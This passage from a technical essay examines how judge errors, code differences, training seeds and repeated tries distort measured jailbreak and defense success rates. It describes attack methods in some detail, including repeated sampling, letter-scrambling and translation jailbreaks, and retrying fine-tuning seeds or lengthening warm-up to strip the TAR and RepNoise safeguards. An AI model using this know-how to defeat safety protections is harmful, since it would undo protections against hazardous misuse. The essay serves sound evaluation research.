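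Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In the same study, a human annotator read 80 answers on which five readings by the grader had all agreed, and disagreed with the grader on 17 of them. On answers where the five readings had split, the annotator agreed with the majority only as often as chance would predict. (The annotator was one of the two authors, though they labeled the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts.)

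A much larger audit suggests that judges do badly on the answers that matter most. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four models with 100 HarmBench requests. An automated judge screened the answers, and people labeled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the text apparently swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. On a sample of the labeled answers, half harmful and half harmless, four other judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier, for instance, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

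Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that the same HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time. The two studies' figures differ largely because they tested the classifier on different answers. Gao used the 596 answers that HarmBench's developers had collected to validate it. Schwinn and colleagues used only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. A typical experiment contains both flagged answers and plain refusals, so the classifier's accuracy there should fall between the two figures. Schwinn and colleagues' audit also can't show how much harm judges miss, because nobody labeled the answers that the first judge passed as safe.

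Gao also measured misses. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the true positive rate. According to Gao's figures, about 270 of the 596 answers were harmful, a true rate of 45%. The last column shows the attack success rate a paper would have reported with each judge, calculated from the judge's precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
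|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Phi and the two Qwen models are small general-purpose chat models that Gao instructed to act as judges. Better instructions might raise their recall, since Gao did not tune them.

### How judge errors change a difference

If a judge makes errors at the same rates on two methods, the expected difference between the measured rates is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, so judge errors shrink the difference. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) chose the best-balanced of several judge combinations, but that combination still missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, defenses X and Y, which truly fail on 10% and 20% of prompts, would show measured failure rates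 of about 42% and 47%. The gap falls from 10 points to 4.6. On 100 prompts, its standard error rises from 5 points to 7, because both measured rates are near one half. Researchers would need more than nine times as many prompts to make up for the judge's errors.

A judge whose error rates differ between methods can reverse their ranking. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from either defense but wrongly flags 12% of X's harmless answers and 1% of Y's. The expected measured rates are then 19.8% for X and 18.8% for Y, so X looks slightly worse although it fails half as often. A defense can cause such a difference by changing how the model writes. Circuit breakers are a defense that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Beyer and colleagues cite work in which a judge wrongly flagged more answers from models with circuit breakers than from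 models without them.

Several studies have found that judges' errors depend on the attack method or the subject of the request. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.3 million answers and found that the attack success rates they produced differed by up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 points for particular models, even though all four models were versions of Mistral 7B. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its judging system against 600 human labels. The system missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so it would underrate an attack that works mainly on biology requests.

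Which of two judges is stricter can depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into rare languages, and a fine-tuned classifier counted 94 successes in 150 cases while a language-model judge counted 4. With an attack that wraps requests in fiction, the classifier counted none and the language-model judge counted 56. Many of the translation "successes" were harmless, since in 31 of 50 answers selected from Vicuna the model had only translated the request back into English.

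A judge that refuses to grade some answers also creates errors that depend on the method. The grader in the layered-safeguards study declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those answers as safe would have lowered the attack success rate without a defense from 74% to 66%. The rate under the strongest defense would have stayed at 3%, because that defense blocked nearly everything before it reached the grader. The defense's measured benefit would have shrunk from 71 to 63 percentage points.

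Attacks that try many times collect more false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, an attack that produces 100 harmless answers to a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success. In one comparison, Schwinn and colleagues found that Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before they corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterwards.

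Their correction, which Gao also recommends, is to multiply the measured success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier on Gao's data, this changes 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. But the correction removes only false positives, so the 8% measured with Qwen2.5-7B stays at about 8%, because that judge mainly errs by missing harmful responses.

Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers in Gao's data. With the same error rates on a model that truly fails on 10% of prompts, it would report a rate of 24%, and only 40% of the answers it flagged would be harmful. Multiplying 24% by the precision of 0.835 from Gao's data gives 20%, twice the true rate. Applying one precision figure to two methods also leaves their order unchanged, so it can't fix a ranking. Solving the formula for the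 expected success rate avoids the first problem:

corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, this gives (0.24 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16), or about 10%, matching the true rate. Researchers still need separate error rates for each method, and estimates from hand-labeled samples are noisy. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense. If 50 of them are harmless, a false positive rate of 16% has a standard error of about 5 points, which alone makes the corrected rate in the example uncertain by nearly 6 points. Researchers can use a check of this size to detect a badly biased judge, but not to confirm a difference of a few points.

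### Differences between implementations

When researchers copy a success rate from an earlier paper, it usually comes from different code. The table gives the results of all six set-ups in which Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. (A chat template is the markup that separates the user's message from the system's instructions.)

| Chat template | Character filter | Arithmetic | Attack success rate |
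|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta | default of a popular GCG program | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta | strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta | non-English characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta | strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | strict | 16-bit | 47% |

The rates for the five versions with a system message have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Some of that may be run-to-run noise, since the table gives only one rate per version. If two research groups each picked one of these versions at random, their results for the same attack on the same model would typically differ by about 8 points, and a difference between their papers would need to exceed about 15 points to stand out. Testing more prompts wouldn't help, but running both methods in the same code would. Some implementation differences are also hard to spot. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, Beyer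 and colleagues found that mishandling a single invisible space could lower GCG's success rate by 28%.

The judge's instructions are also part of the implementation. Weng and colleagues gave five judges a safety policy and a reworded version that three human annotators confirmed had the same meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than repeating the same query did, though the newest and largest judge showed no such effect. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Published judges also apply different standards because their developers started from different definitions of a successful jailbreak, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out.

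## Noise from training: fine-tuning seeds, data order and pretraining runs

Answers, attack runs and verdicts can all vary even when the model's weights are fixed. A claim about a training method must also account for variation in the weights, because repeating the same training recipe produces a different checkpoint.

### What a seed controls during training

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates how changing each weight would affect the model's error on them, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. The seed fixes the order of the examples and any random initial weights. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model's weights, so only newly added parts, if any, start out random. Some recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, and the seed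 fixes that selection too.

The seed doesn't control rounding. Rounding is less repeatable in training than in text generation because, for speed, some of the GPU programs used in training add numbers in an order that changes from run to run. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. Researchers can switch this behavior off, which reduces speed by about 15%, but they can't reproduce a particular run's rounding errors the way they can reproduce random draws by reusing a seed.

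### How a tiny difference grows

A difference this small grows during training, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier twice with the same random choices, but in one run they changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.3 points after two passes, and 10.4 points after three. By the end of training, after 500 passes, the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points, with both models near 90%.

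Models that reach the same accuracy can still make different mistakes. Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 copies for each of four sources of randomness: initial weights, data order, random alterations of the images, and rounding. For each source, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.25 points, and two copies typically disagreed on more than 10% of the test images. When they varied all four at once, the standard deviation was 0.26, whereas independent effects of that size would have combined to give about 0.47. So once two runs differ at all, they end up about as far apart as if every source had varied, and fixing the data order but not the initial weights barely reduces the variation.

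The timing of the difference also matters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that an extremely small disturbance early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect shrinks quickly when the disturbance comes later. Summers and Dinneen saw a slower decline. They kept runs identical up to a chosen point and let one source of randomness vary from then on. Even when the randomness began after 50 of the 500 passes, the finished models varied nearly as much as when it was present from the start. The results may differ because the first study tested a single disturbance and the second tested continuing randomness. Both suggest that fine-tuning should produce less variation than pretraining, since it starts from weights that are well past the early phase.

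### Early measurements

Fine-tuning can still be unstable, especially on small datasets. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports 2,100 fine-tuning runs of BERT on four language tasks, varying only two seeds. One set the initial weights of a new final layer, which made up 0.0006% of the model, and the other set the order of the examples. On a task with about 2,500 training examples, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 points. It averaged 6.6 points among runs with the same initial weights and 6.7 among runs with the same data order. On a task with 67,000 examples, the standard deviation was 0.28 points.

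Some of the runs on the small tasks failed and scored about the same as always guessing the most common answer. The 6.9 points therefore come from a mixture of working and failed runs, and a typical pair of working runs would differ by less. But the best run reached 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier papers that used the same model and settings. A paper that reported only its best run could have claimed a seven-point gain without changing the method.

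Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared more sources of chance on five tasks, with 200 training runs for each source. The sample of data used for training and testing produced the most variance. The initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as the data order. Tuning the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step) produced as much variance on average as the initial weights. Together, these sources produced variation about as large as the published improvements on the same tasks. In simulations based on these measurements, comparing one run of each method produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter.

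Bouthillier and colleagues also explain why repeated runs can be less informative than they look. Suppose researchers average *k* runs that share some random choice, such as one set of tuned hyperparameters. If a single run has variance *V* and any two runs have a correlation of *ρ*, then

variance of the average = *V*/*k* + *ρV*(*k* − 1)/*k*.

As *k* grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches *ρV*. A thousand runs with a correlation of 0.5 are no better than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found that, on the task where it helped most, averaging over initial weights alone was about as good as two fully independent runs, however many seeds they used. Many safety papers that report several seeds face a similar limit, because all their fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained model.

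These two studies used tasks with right and wrong answers and models much smaller than today's chatbots, so their figures are weak evidence of how much a new seed changes a refusal rate.

### Fine-tuning seeds and harmful answers

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tests this directly and is the source of the harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82 mentioned earlier. Researchers at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each of the four combinations with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from fine-tuning Llama on its own answers to the same questions, bringing the total to 150. They tested the checkpoints on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that covers 44 kinds of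 harm.

Harmless fine-tuning substantially weakened the models' refusals in all four combinations, an effect large enough that seed noise doesn't change the conclusion. Seed noise could still change conclusions about smaller effects. Averaged over five seeds, the Llama models gave more harmful answers at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that researchers with only one training run could have concluded the opposite.

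The scores of 0.73 and 0.82 belong to Llama after four passes through Dolly. A range of nine points across five seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points, the figure used in the first section for retraining X and Y. That is probably too high as a typical value, because the nine points are the widest range among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. Even if the standard deviation were only 2.3 points for every combination, about one range in 20 would be that wide by chance. Sampling answers at temperature 0.7 also adds to the range, and could contribute a standard deviation of up to 2 points on 440 prompts.

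A side experiment by Chang and colleagues is closer to what the developer of a defense does. They took one model, OLMo 2 1B, after its first stage of safety training and ran the second stage with three seeds, which changed only the order of the examples. The largest gap in refusal rates between seeds was 2.8 points on StrongREJECT, 6.3 on the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, and 7.6 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Similarly, *Safety for Whom?* found that a second seed changed the rate of needless refusals by up to 8 points but the rate of unsafe answers by much less. A five-point drop in needless refusals may therefore come from the seed rather than the defense.

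These results are relevant to claims that one defense will beat another when both are trained again. They don't cover variation from repeating pretraining, because all the models in each comparison started from the same pretrained weights.

### Separating the pretraining run from the data

The main experiment by Chang and colleagues does cover pretraining. The base models come from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes, each consisting of a text source and a method of filtering it. Each recipe has three pretraining runs, and each run was post-trained with two seeds, which again changed only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times at temperature 1. The WildGuard classifier labeled every answer as a refusal or not, and a model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its answers that were not refusals.

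To see whether two models fail on the same prompts, Chang and colleagues correlated their failure rates across all the prompts. But 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. The researchers estimated this ceiling by splitting each model's answers into two sets of ten and correlating the failure rates from the two sets. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the rates from all 20 answers is 2*h*/(1 + *h*). Dividing by the reliabilities of the two models, *R*₁ and *R*₂, removes the effect of response noise:

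corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

In a first batch of twelve models, the reliabilities were around 0.945. Models from the same pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930, which the correction raises to 0.984 (0.930/0.945). Models from different runs on the same data had a measured correlation of 0.767, which rises to 0.81. When Chang and colleagues trained these twelve models again with the same post-training seeds, the old and new versions had a measured correlation of 0.945 and a corrected one of 0.9999. This supports the correction, since nearly identical models should correlate almost perfectly.

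| What the two models share | Corrected correlation, all 25 recipes |
|---|---|
| pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 |
| data recipe only | 0.811 |
| neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. At least among these recipes, which jailbreaks work on a model depends much more on the pretraining run than on its training data.

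Most jailbreaks still carry over from one training run to another. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts on which one model failed most often and tried them on a second model trained on the same data in a different run. The second model's failure rate on those prompts was only about 7% lower, in relative terms, than the first model's.

### Rankings of attacks

The differences between runs matter more when researchers rank attacks. The prompts included 91 jailbreak templates, fixed texts into which an attacker can insert different harmful requests. The template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of cases after post-training with a new seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data.

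Large leads also reversed. If one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order flipped 2.2% of the time on another model from the same pretraining run. It flipped 25.3% of the time on a model from a different run on the same data, where 50% would mean that the first result carried no information. Leads of more than 20 points flipped 0.05% and 8.9% of the time. (Chang and colleagues registered most of their predictions in advance, but chose these size groups after seeing the data.)

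The rate for each template comes from only 5 to 24 prompts, so it is a poor estimate of how well the template would work on other requests. The small sample of prompts can't explain the reversals, since every model received the same ones. Response noise can't explain many of them either, because it also affects comparisons between models from one pretraining run, where reversals were rare. A ranking of attacks on a single open model is thus good evidence about that model and close relatives with the same base. Ranking attacks for models in general requires tests on several independently pretrained models, even if the measured leads are large.

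### Average failure rates

Most papers report an average over all prompts. Chang and colleagues split the variation in the 150 models' average failure rates by source. The data recipe contributed a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the pretraining run 2.7 and the post-training seed 2.1. With 64,240 answers per model, response noise contributed only 0.15 points.

After correction for the judge's errors, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 12% to 70% for the data recipe and 16% to 59% for the pretraining run. Using a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the judge without this correction gave shares of 23% for the data recipe and 49% for the pretraining run.

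The standard deviations show how precisely a few models can measure a data recipe. If researchers average over *B* pretraining runs with *S* post-training seeds each, then

standard error = √( 2.7²/*B* + 2.1²/(*B* × *S*) ).

| Pretraining runs | Post-training seeds per run | Standard error of the average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 points |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 points |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 points |
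| 3 | 1 | 1.99 points |
| 3 | 4 | 1.69 points |
| 12 | 1 | about 1 point (extrapolated) |

Four post-training seeds on one pretraining run are less useful than one seed on each of two runs because, as Bouthillier and colleagues explained, the four models share any peculiarities of their common base. These standard errors also leave out prompt noise, so they apply only to the 3,212 prompts in the test.

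Comparisons of one model per recipe gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, partly because the noise is about as large as the differences between recipes. In the table, the recipes' averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and a single model typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.44 points. If both follow a normal distribution, a single comparison should be wrong about 25% of the time, close to what Chang and colleagues observed. The error rate ranged from 45% for recipes less than 1 point apart to 0.6% for recipes at least 8 points apart.

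### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one model twice more with its original seed. The reruns began with the same weights and used the same data order, so they differed only through rounding. In a short test with the same set-up, the weights differed slightly after the first step and by about 2% of their overall size after 100 steps. After the full 69,369 steps of training, each rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would have been.

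Pretraining reruns with the same seed also behaved almost like runs with different seeds. After safety training, models built on different runs from the same seed had an average corrected correlation of 0.844. For the same data recipe, the average was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared one pretraining run. In another test, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no measurable difference, with correlations of 0.822 for each and 0.823 for runs that shared neither. Others therefore need a model's weights to recreate its weaknesses, because the pretraining seed isn't enough.

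Post-training was much more repeatable. When Chang and colleagues repeated it on the same base models with the same seeds, the weights differed about a quarter as much as they did between seeds, and no model's average failure rate on the jailbreak prompts moved by more than 1 point. The second round also divided the computation among the GPUs differently, so rounding differences within a fixed set-up may be smaller. These results fit Kwok and colleagues' finding that small disturbances matter less later in training. They also mean that publishing a fine-tuning seed helps others check a result.

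### How far the pretraining results reach

The largest models in the study have one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots. The drop in correlation from a new pretraining run was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. Three sizes on one data recipe are too few to predict what happens in much larger models. The smallest models also failed on 78% of answers and the largest on 49%, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of weak refusals. A direct test would take a lot of compute, since each run in a set of ten seven-billion-parameter runs cited by Chang and colleagues took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

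The judge is another weakness, because WildGuard often labeled a refusal as compliance. Two of the researchers checked a sample of answers by hand and found that only 53% of those WildGuard had counted as failures were actual failures. Correcting for this lowers the average failure rate across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

Such errors could inflate the main result. Models from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical answers, so the judge would make the same mistakes on them and they would seem more alike than they are. To test this, the two researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's verdicts. With their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs. On the same answers, the difference was 0.203 with the judge's labels. Neither figure includes the correction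 for response noise. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the judge, but its size is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference with human labels runs from 0.036 to 0.294.

All 150 models also received the same safety training, which limits what can be concluded about defenses. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of three base models with different public safety data. Models that shared a pretraining run but not their safety data had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety data. Changing the safety data therefore had a larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than repeating the pretraining did. Nearly all of the drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on the prompts built from the 91 jailbreak templates, which come from HarmBench. The original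 safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak that were similar to the test prompts.

### Training methods and finished checkpoints

This change of safety data is the closest the study comes to comparing two defenses. It lowered the failure rate from 49% to 25% on one data recipe, from 52% to 36% on another and from 52% to 38% on a third. These improvements of 14 to 24 points are far larger than the 2 or 3 points of variation that a new seed or pretraining run typically adds, so one training run of each defense would probably have shown which was better. It would not have reliably shown how much better, because the benefit varied with the base model's data.

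The evidence for the 10-point gap between defenses X and Y is weaker. Suppose researchers apply both defenses to the same pretrained model, and a new post-training seed moves each failure rate by 2.1 points, as it did for Chang and colleagues. With one training run per defense and 100 prompts, the standard error of the gap rises from 5 points to √(5² + 2.1² + 2.1²), or 5.8, so the gap falls from 2 standard errors to 1.7.

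A claim about models from new pretraining runs must also account for variation between those runs. If an unusually weak base model hurts both defenses equally, its effect cancels out of the difference and the gap is still 1.7 standard errors. If the base model's effects on X and Y are unrelated, the pretraining term of 2.7 points applies to each defense separately, and the gap falls to 1.4 standard errors. Chang and colleagues didn't measure how much of the effect cancels. Their models also failed about half the time by the judge's count, and failure rates of 10% or 20% may well vary less from seed to seed.

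A test of one deployed checkpoint remains valid despite variation between training runs. When a company tests a model and releases exactly those weights, the random choices made in training are part of the product. If the attack success rate is 10%, users face a model with that rate, within the errors from prompts, answers, attack runs and judges, even if retraining would have produced 7% or 13%. But the rate may not hold for another checkpoint. A company that retrains its model needs to test it again, even if the data and the recipe are unchanged, and so does a customer who fine-tunes it. An attacker who fine-tunes the model can try several seeds and keep the most harmful result.

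## When the worst run matters more than the average

An attacker who fine-tunes a model under five seeds needs only one of the five runs to work, and someone who asks a chatbot for the same forbidden instructions twenty times is in a similar position. For attackers like these, the right estimand is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, where *k* is the number of tries the attacker can make, rather than the success rate of an average try.

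### Any of k tries

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that one try succeeds on prompt *i*. Averaging the earlier formula for repeated independent tries over all prompts gives

any-of-*k* success rate = average over prompts of [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*].

Two defenses with the same single-try rate can have very different any-of-*k* rates. Suppose defense A fails on 10% of tries for every prompt, while defense B always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest. The table also includes defense Y from the earlier example, which never fails on 60% of prompts.

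| Tries per prompt (*k*) | Defense A | Defense B | Defense Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 38% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10% | 40% |

With a single try, Y looks twice as bad as A, but with five or more tries, A is the weaker defense. Sampling one answer per prompt can't distinguish A from B, however many prompts the test includes, because they differ only in how the chance of failure is spread across prompts.

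For the same reason, researchers can't get the any-of-*k* rate by putting the average success rate into the formula. For Y, that would give 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, instead of 40%. The shortcut is exact only when every prompt is equally easy to break, and otherwise it gives too high a figure. (Requiring all *k* verdicts to agree, as Monteuuis and colleagues proposed, has the opposite effect and lowers the rate as *k* grows.)

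### Asking again without a jailbreak

To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They collected 49 answers per request under each of 49 sampling configurations. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature.

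The two rates diverged because a higher temperature spread the successes over more requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancel in the average, but a request that goes from 0% to 3% has a 78% chance of at least one success in 49 tries. The experiment copied one by Huang and colleagues, who had concluded that some sampling configurations make models more vulnerable. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the configurations matter mainly in combination with many tries.

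Repetition can also make a jailbreak look better than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 chances per request, but their baseline was a single answer to the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the baseline on Llama 2 7B with 50 answers per request at a temperature of 2, and its success rate was 83%. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Some of the 160 requests were also innocuous (one asks for tips on using adult dating apps), and 31% of the requests had succeeded on the first try. The 83% is a poor guide to how dangerous Llama 2 is, but it undermines the claim that most of those jailbreaks work better than repeating the plain request.

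Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 clearly harmful requests and an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Llama 2 7B produced no successes when they made each request once. When they made each request 100 times, a keyword judge found at least one success on every request, and a language-model judge found at least one on half. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and nobody checked either judge against human labels. Since each extra answer is another chance for a false positive, the true rate may be below 50%.

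### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Estimating each prompt's *p*ᵢ from 100 tries and putting that into the formula takes less compute than testing every prompt 1,000 times, but it can miss rare successes. If a prompt breaks on 0.5% of tries, there is a 61% chance that it never breaks in 100 tries. Its estimated *p*ᵢ is then zero, and the formula predicts that it will never break, although the chance that it breaks at least once in 1,000 tries is 99%.

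These hard-to-break prompts largely determine the average success rate after many tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed repeated attacks on several commercial models and Llama 3 8B, using 159 HarmBench prompts. On any single prompt, the chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. If all prompts broke on 1% of tries, 37% would be unbroken after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. The average success rates for the commercial models improved much more slowly, following a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens when enough prompts have success probabilities very close to zero. Llama 3 8B had no such group of prompts, since all of them broke within the allotted tries, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

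Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting method called SABER. It assumes that the *p*ᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One of its two parameters, α, describes how heavily the prompts cluster near zero, with a smaller α meaning more of them. SABER estimates α from the number of successes on each prompt in *n* tries and then predicts the result of a larger number of tries, *N*:

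any-of-*N* rate = 1 − (1 − any-of-*n* rate) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

If an attack breaks 60% of prompts within 100 tries and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on two models with two judges. SABER's predictions of the success rate at 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries per prompt, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average and 6 at worst. The shortcut's predictions were off by 12 points on average. One of the attacks randomly changes letters and capitalization. On a single try against GPT-4.1-mini, it did worse than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. It overtook ADV-LLM at 15 tries, and by 1,000 tries its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

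The forecasts are less certain than these errors suggest. SABER's confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in α but treats the any-of-*n* rate as exact. A 60% rate measured on 159 prompts has a standard error of about 4 points when generalized to new prompts. The "true" rates at 1,000 tries also depend on the judge. For the letter-changing attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other. Even the lower figure may be too high, because false positives accumulate over 1,000 tries.

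### Two safeguards against fine-tuning

Retrying helps an attacker even more in fine-tuning than in prompting, because a successful fine-tuning run yields a checkpoint that will answer many harmful requests, while a successful jailbreak prompt usually yields only one harmful answer.

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and a few steps can remove ordinary refusal training. Two research groups published safeguards meant to survive this. One of them, RepNoise, trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful material resemble random noise. Its developers reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

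The other safeguard is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024). They first scramble the model's representations of hazardous knowledge. Then, during training, they simulate 64-step fine-tuning attacks and adjust the weights so that the attacks fail to restore the knowledge. They tested the result on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which random guessing would score 25%.

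Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the original attacks on both published checkpoints with five seeds each. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. Their only change was to shuffle the fine-tuning examples, which the original code had kept in a fixed order. The original scores fell within the range of the new runs. But at two of the three learning rates (the size of each training step), the most harmful of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

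The results for TAR were similar. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 25% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The original paper reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. These figures were also within the range of the new runs. Yet for each attack, the best of five runs scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

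So the original figures were plausible for a single run, but poor evidence that attackers couldn't recover the knowledge. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker who makes ten runs has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Qi and colleagues also looked into why some runs failed. TAR made the first updates of an attack extremely large, which could wreck the model before it relearned anything. The researchers lengthened the warm-up, an initial period of smaller steps, from 30 steps to 100, and gradually reduced the step size afterwards. The attack then consistently recovered most of the score. An attacker whose results vary widely between seeds can take this as a hint that the training is unstable and fix it instead of relying on a lucky seed.

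Averaging over attacks had hidden another weakness. The original TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which varied how the model was fine-tuned on the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights, and these two largely broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks leave the score at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the mean is only 28%.

### The reply from TAR's developers

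In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the results vary with the order of the data and traced part of the problem to a software fault. A Hugging Face data loader had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one, so their test attacks used only data orders that also occurred in the simulated attacks during TAR's training. After they fixed this, 1,000-step attacks gave variable results.

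They maintain that TAR remains robust for 500 steps, across different data orders and against nearly all of their attacks. The revised results average each of 26 attacks, which run for 500 steps by default, over three seeds. The resulting biosecurity score is 35.2% after the attacks, compared with 28.1% before them and 70.5% for a model without any safeguard.

This is good evidence that TAR makes a typical short attack much less effective, but an average over three seeds and 26 attacks doesn't measure what a persistent attacker would achieve. The limit of 500 steps is also hard to defend, because Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who won't use a significant fraction of pretraining compute, and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning are far below that. In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) likewise found that TAR was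 better than no safeguard but that the same attack could succeed or fail depending on the initialization.

For some purposes the average over seeds is the right quantity. Qi and colleagues distinguish the security problem, in which someone tries to remove a safeguard, from the safety problem, in which a user removes it by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records will usually do so once and has no reason to pick the most harmful of several runs, so the average describes its risk well.

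### An attack's best setting

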